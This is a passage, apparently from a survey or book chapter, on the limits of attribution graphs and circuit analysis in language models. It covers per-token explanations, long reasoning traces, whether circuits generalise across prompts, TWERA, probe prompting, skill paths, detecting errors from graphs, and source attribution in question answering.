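Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples in their paper come from this quarter, and they say even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The estimate is useful because papers rarely report how often a method fails, but it is only a rough impression. The researchers say the rate is hard to quantify, and "satisfying" depends on the person judging. They also chose which prompts to investigate, rather than taking a random sample of what people ask Claude. The rate could well be lower for a difficult prompt that somebody needs explained. However, the estimate predates the work on attention, which explained some prompts on which the method had previously failed.

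In another medical example, a man has become tired and short of breath over a month, and his ankles swell by the evening. The model suggests asking about chest pain. The graph has features for heart failure, with clear inputs from the swelling and the breathlessness, and features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The second group gets only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. Asking about chest pain would be a good way to tell the two conditions apart. The graph was readable, but Lindsey and colleagues could not determine from it whether the model chose the question for that reason.

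Lindsey and colleagues report that when a graph does work, an experienced reader can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it. The low success rate matters more when the purpose is to rule something out. They warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only very modest evidence that it was safe, because their method could easily have missed the problem.

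### One token at a time

An attribution graph explains the choice of one output token. For the bleach and ammonia request, Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the word "I", because Claude's refusals usually begin with "I apologize". This is a reasonable way to study the decision to refuse, but it doesn't explain how the model produced the reasons in the rest of its reply.

A graph for one token can still include influences from much earlier in the text. The model continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" leads back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a line ending in "habit". But the graph treats "His hunger was like a starving" as input, even though the model wrote those words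 itself. Finding out whether the planned rhyme influenced the choice of "starving" requires another graph, traced from that word.

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Making a graph for every token would mean thousands of graphs, each with hundreds of nodes after pruning, and someone would have to connect them. *Thought Anchors* (2025) argues that studying single passes through the model is too fine-grained for understanding such long reasoning, and analyzes whole sentences instead.

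Most attempts to handle longer outputs make a similar compromise. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses "attribution graph" for a different kind of graph, in which nodes are pieces of text and edges measure how much each generated piece depended on the prompt and on earlier output. The weights of the edges into each piece add up to 1, as in the influence matrix described earlier, and the method sums over paths in the same way.

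Suppose an answer depends 70% on a reasoning step, 20% on word A of the prompt and 10% on word B. The reasoning step depends 25% on A and 75% on B. Based on direct effects alone, A seems twice as important as B. Adding the route through the reasoning step gives A a total of $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.25 = 0.375$ and B a total of $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.625$. The paper reports that accounting for such indirect routes improved the faithfulness of the attributions by up to 40% on average.

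The amount of computation is a further obstacle. According to *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, existing methods for attributing a generated sequence to its input need computation that grows with the square of the sequence's length, so a reasoning trace ten times as long takes a hundred times as much. These methods also assign much of the importance to the reasoning tokens, leaving little for the original prompt. The paper's method, FlashTrace, computes attributions for a whole span of tokens in one pass instead of one token at a time.

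*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* presents AttriCoT, a method that doesn't require looking inside the model. It divides the reasoning into units and estimates how much each one affects the probability of the units after it. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. In tests on five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT's attributions predicted the effects of changing the text better than the alternative methods' attributions did.

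These methods identify which words mattered to an answer, including words the model wrote itself. They can show that an answer depended on the third sentence of the reasoning, but not how the model produced or used that sentence. A researcher could use one of these methods to find the decisive sentence, then build a graph of features for a token in it. That would make the work manageable, but the researcher would still have to choose which token to explain.

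## Whether the explanation carries over to other inputs

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 has a path through a feature for "6 plus 9". On 47 + 38 this feature is inactive, so the path disappears. The model presumably has a similar feature for "7 plus 8", but the first graph doesn't show it. A reader who wants to know how the model adds has to guess which parts of the graph depend on the particular numbers.

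The edge weights don't carry over either. Ameisen and colleagues split the direct effect of one feature on another into a part that passes only through the residual stream and a part that passes through attention heads. Suppose one unit of the source feature adds 0.5 to the target through the residual stream, and a head adds another 2 multiplied by its attention weight. If the source has an activation of 4 and the attention weight is 0.3, the edge is $4 \times (0.5 + 2 \times 0.3) = 4.4$. On another prompt, with an activation of 1 and an attention weight of 0.05, the same edge is $1 \times (0.5 + 2 \times 0.05) = 0.6$. Only the 0.5 and the 2 are fixed by the model, since the activation and the attention weight depend on the prompt.

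Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. For example, the tangent to $x^2$ at 3 is $6x - 9$. At 3.1 it gives 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61, but at 6 it gives 27 instead of 36. Researchers have to find by experiment how far a prompt can differ from the original before the graph becomes similarly wrong.

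### How much circuits differ between prompts

Even prompts for the same simple task can produce different circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced indirect-object sentences one at a time and grouped the traces by similarity. In GPT-2 Small, the traces split into two clear groups according to the order of the names. One group included "When Amy and Laura got a snack, Laura gave it to", and the other included sentences that begin "When Laura and Amy". The traces from a Gemma model had no such sharp boundary and seemed to depend on finer details of the wording.

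*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* mixed examples of four tasks and grouped them without using the task labels. In all three models, every group contained only one task, and many contained only one kind of example from that task. In GPT-2, for instance, indirect-object sentences with two people and those with three were in separate groups. A circuit for one sentence therefore carries over better to other sentences built the same way than to the task as a whole.

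But two circuits can share components that aren't specific to the task. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and MLPs were highly consistent within a task, yet ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy by about as much as ablating the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for different tasks shared mostly MLPs, along with a few general-purpose heads. So these large components carry over partly because the model uses them for almost everything. Circuits of single neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent from one example to the next.

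Transcoder features have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Two graphs could show the model reaching the same word in the same way without sharing a feature at that step. Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by grouping related features by hand, which makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises.

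### Weights that hold for every input

A transcoder offers a way around the prompt-specific numbers, because its encoder and decoder vectors never change. In the notation used earlier, the *virtual weight* from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$V_{st} = \left(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\!\top} e_t$$

This is the 0.5 in the example above, the effect of one unit of $s$ on $t$ through the residual stream. Computing it for every pair of features would give a wiring diagram of the whole replacement model.

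Most of this diagram is misleading. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap and nearly every pair has some weight between them. Two features that are never active on the same text can have a large virtual weight between them that never affects anything. This is called interference. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game, many of the connected features had no obvious relation to games.

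They correct for this by measuring how active the two features are together on real text. Their corrected weight, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of the source, with more weight on text where the target is strongly active. A simpler version counts all text on which the target is active at all, but weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning.

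Here are three made-up sources for the same target:

| Source | Virtual weight | Average activation, weighted by the target | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the target | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sometimes active with it | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Very active whenever the target is | 0.1 | 40 | 4 |

The correction rightly removes the first source. When Ameisen and colleagues reordered the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense. But the third source now ranks first despite having almost no virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues often saw this in practice, so a high TWERA can reflect which features appear together more than how the model connects them.

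TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together and their TWERA is zero, however strong the connection. This matters for the "known answer" features, because the main thing to explain is how they suppress "can't answer" features. The formula also leaves out every effect that passes through attention. One could compute a separate weight through each head, but using these weights would require knowing what each head attends to and when, and they would still miss effects that pass through several heads in turn.

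Ameisen and colleagues found global connections mostly difficult to understand, with some exceptions. For example, the inputs to features for harmful requests included features for many specific kinds of harm.

### All the sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99

Interference is less of a problem within a narrow subject, because researchers can discard all the features unrelated to it. Ameisen and colleagues reused the 10,000 addition prompts from their study of 36 + 59. They kept the features active on at least 10 of these prompts and examined the virtual weights between them without using TWERA.

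Most of the remaining connections were readable, and together they form a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. For example, a feature for saying a number that ends in 5 receives input from "6 plus 9", "7 plus 8" and other pairs whose sums end in 5. Someone who knows this pattern can predict roughly what the graph for 47 + 38 will look like, although many of its features will be different.

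The wider view also showed that the procedure is less tidy than it had seemed. Many features push the output directly towards answers that fit what they detect. For example, the lookup feature for "6 plus 9" directly raises the score of every number ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers. Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as a graph of heuristics.

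Few tasks other than addition can be checked this completely. The connections in the study are also those of the transcoder, so it remains uncertain whether Claude itself adds this way.

### Testing features on related prompts

Another approach starts with the graph for one prompt and then checks how active its features are on a few other prompts. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use this to group features automatically instead of by hand.

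The main example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B. A language model picks out the important concepts and writes four or five short probe prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program records where each feature is most active on each probe. Fixed rules then sort the features into four roles: detecting one word, detecting a concept across several words, representing a relation, or promoting a word that the model is about to output. Features with the same role and name form a group.

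The probes can change how we interpret a feature. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in layer 20 was active only on the word "is", so it could have been detecting that word. On the probes, it was most active on the "the" in "the capital city", just before "capital", so Birardi and Paulo label it as a feature for saying "capital".

For the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The resulting graph has a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-annotated version with 21 features has scores of 0.70 and 0.30, though a graph with twenty times as many features should score higher anyway.

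The researchers also tested whether the groups work on other prompts. For a question about Fort Wayne, which is in Indiana, they suppressed the features in the Indiana groups and added those in the Minnesota groups. The model's answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. They ran 44,596 such interventions across four subject areas and left the attention patterns free to change. As controls, they used the same number of random features in each layer, and the features with the most influence in the graph regardless of label. They counted a swap as successful if the first piece of the new answer appeared anywhere in the model's continuation.

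| Subject | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The success rates for labelled groups use the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair, with a search over strengths when the default strength failed. The best single combination, applied to every pair of states without the search, succeeds 43.6% of the time. The random controls also included a search, but tried three sets of features instead of seven combinations. This difference can't explain a gap of 72 percentage points. The definition of success is also lenient. In one swap between paintings that counted as successful, the original painter's name remained much more likely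 than the new one.

In three of the four subjects, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but they almost never produced the intended new answer. Suppressing an answer is evidently much easier than replacing it with a particular alternative, so experiments that only suppress the answer are weak evidence that a label is right.

I think these results are evidence that features carry over, at least between questions of the same form. They are weaker evidence that the edges carry over, because the swaps add and remove whole groups without testing how one group affects another. All four subjects involve two steps of factual recall in one small model, and the English rules produced incoherent groups on a French prompt.

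### Separating a skill from the rest of the prompt

A circuit for one prompt mixes parts that apply to other prompts with parts specific to that text. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two in GPT-2 Small. One skill they study is induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern. Given "Generate a question with a", the model predicts "question" because that word followed "a" the first time. But the prediction also depends on the other words (the background effect) and on what usually follows "a" (the self effect).

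For each sample, Chen and colleagues write one altered text that keeps only the background and another that keeps only the last token's own effect. They extract circuits for all three versions and look for paths, meaning chains of connected components. The skill effect of a path $p$ is

$$\text{Eff}(p) = \frac{\text{samples with } p \text{ in the original circuit and in neither altered one}}{\text{all samples}}$$

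Suppose a path appears in the original circuits of all 100 samples but also in an altered circuit for 60 of them, so its effect is 0.4. A second path appears in the original circuits of 80 samples and in an altered circuit for only 10 of those samples, so its effect is 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, which is within the range that worked best, only the second path counts as part of the skill.

To follow a path through an MLP, the method must separate the MLP's response to attention from its response to everything else. These separate responses may not add up to the MLP's actual output, so the method adds a compensation term for the difference. For example, a neuron that applies ReLU to the sum of 2 and −1 outputs 1. Applying ReLU to each number separately gives 2 and 0, so the compensation is −1. The decomposition is exact only because this term accounts for the interaction between the inputs,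 but the skill paths leave the term out.

Removing the skill paths reduced the model's agreement with its original answers from 100% to between 0% and 8%. Removing a similar number of random paths (500) reduced it to between 18% and 30%. This shows that the skill paths matter, but not that they are specific to each skill, since removing the paths for any one skill also destroyed performance on the samples for all the others. Chen and colleagues expect this because they believe the more complex skills contain the simpler ones.

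Comparing overlaps is more informative. Ordinary circuits for induction shared between 5% and 19% of their edges with circuits for the simpler skill of reading the previous token. With skill paths, the overlap was 67% to 79%. Paths for choosing a later year also overlapped heavily with the previous-token skill, but much less with induction, which that task shouldn't need. These induction figures give the share of induction's edges that also belong to the simpler skill. Testing the claim that induction contains the simpler skill requires the share of the simpler skill's edges that also belong to induction, which would be high even if induction also used many edges of its own.

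### Predicting mistakes from the graph

Regularities across graphs may also be useful to a program, even when no person can read them. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether a wrong reasoning step can be detected from its graph. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and made a graph for each step of the model's reasoning. They then pruned each graph, summarized it with statistics such as the number of active features, their average influence and how densely they connect, and trained a classifier on those statistics.

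The table gives the AUROC, the percentage chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 50. In the Boolean problems, the task is to evaluate logical expressions, and GSM8K is a set of maths word problems.

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
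| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The classifier beat every alternative that Zhao and colleagues tried on the kind of problem it was trained on, but it transferred poorly. When tested on a new kind of problem, it did worse than the best method without graphs in five of six cases, and worse than guessing in two. Training on all three kinds mostly restored its performance, so a single classifier can learn several patterns of error, but it has to be trained on each one.

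An AUROC of 70 is also far too low to rely on. On GSM8K, a threshold that catches 95% of the wrong steps also flags about 80% of the right ones. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker and present it as a way to study errors. The shape of the graph matters less than the features' activations and influence. Leaving out the statistics on connections reduced the arithmetic score from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out those on activations and influence reduced it to 88.3.

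In one case, the classifier helped find the cause of a mistake. While evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, partly because a last-layer feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. When Zhao and colleagues set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature. These repairs show that the graphs can help with debugging, but two cases are too few to tell how often they do.

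### Finding the source of an answer

The clearest practical use so far comes from a circuit for a whole task. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about a given document. Such a model can copy the answer from the document or recall it from training. To tell these apart, the researchers changed the answers in some documents. If a passage says that the Space Needle is in New York, a model that answers "New York" must be using the passage. In other documents, they replaced the answer with something meaningless, such as a dash, so that the model recalled the answer from training.

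The circuits for copied and recalled answers were quite different. Corrupting about ten attention heads reduced the probability of a copied answer to below 5% on average. Recalled answers depended on more than 30 heads, and MLPs were more important. The copying circuit also carried over to three standard sets of questions that were not used to find it. Ablating it on those questions reduced accuracy much more than ablating a random circuit.

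One head in the copying circuit attended strongly to the answer in the document. Basu and colleagues traced each answer to its source by choosing the sentences this head attended to most, which requires no extra run of the model. This method generally identified the right sentence more often than asking the model for its source or searching for similar text. Adding the chosen sentences to the prompt improved answer accuracy by up to 9%.

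However, the same head also attends to the planted text when the model answers from memory instead. This is useful for steering the model back to the document, but it means the head can attend to a passage that the answer didn't come from. So even if the head reliably locates the answer in a document, it doesn't necessarily explain why the model gave the answer it did.

### Whether a local account is enough

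An explanation of one answer arguably doesn't need to carry over to other inputs. An engineer can explain why a bridge fell by pointing to a rusted bolt, without having a theory of all bridges. Similarly, a patient who asks why a model recommended one treatment wants to know what happened in that run. On this view, a graph for one prompt isn't faulty just because another prompt has a different graph.

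The opposing view is that explaining an event involves saying what would have happened under different conditions. The rusted bolt explains the collapse only because rusted bolts tend to break and the bridge would have stood with a sound one. If a graph shows that a model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, we expect the model to go from Houston to Texas as well, and from Oakland to California. If neither happened, we would doubt that the middle step represented the state. A graph that allows no such predictions is hard to distinguish from a record of which numbers were large.

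Ameisen and colleagues agree with the second view about the goal. They say the "North Star" of circuit research is to find units and connections that are interpretable and valid everywhere, and that their own work falls short because its graphs are only locally valid. They still spend most of their paper on local graphs because those are what they can currently read.

The two views are closer than they seem, because even a local explanation has to hold for small changes to the query. It is hard to decide which changes count as small. Swapping the order of two names looks trivial to a person, but in GPT-2 Small it is enough to move a sentence from one group of circuits to the other. A graph that fails on the reordered sentence may still correctly explain the original. Researchers could make the question testable by predicting, before they compute any more graphs, which changes to the query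 should leave the explanation intact and which should alter a particular step. They could then run the changed queries and count how many predictions were correct.
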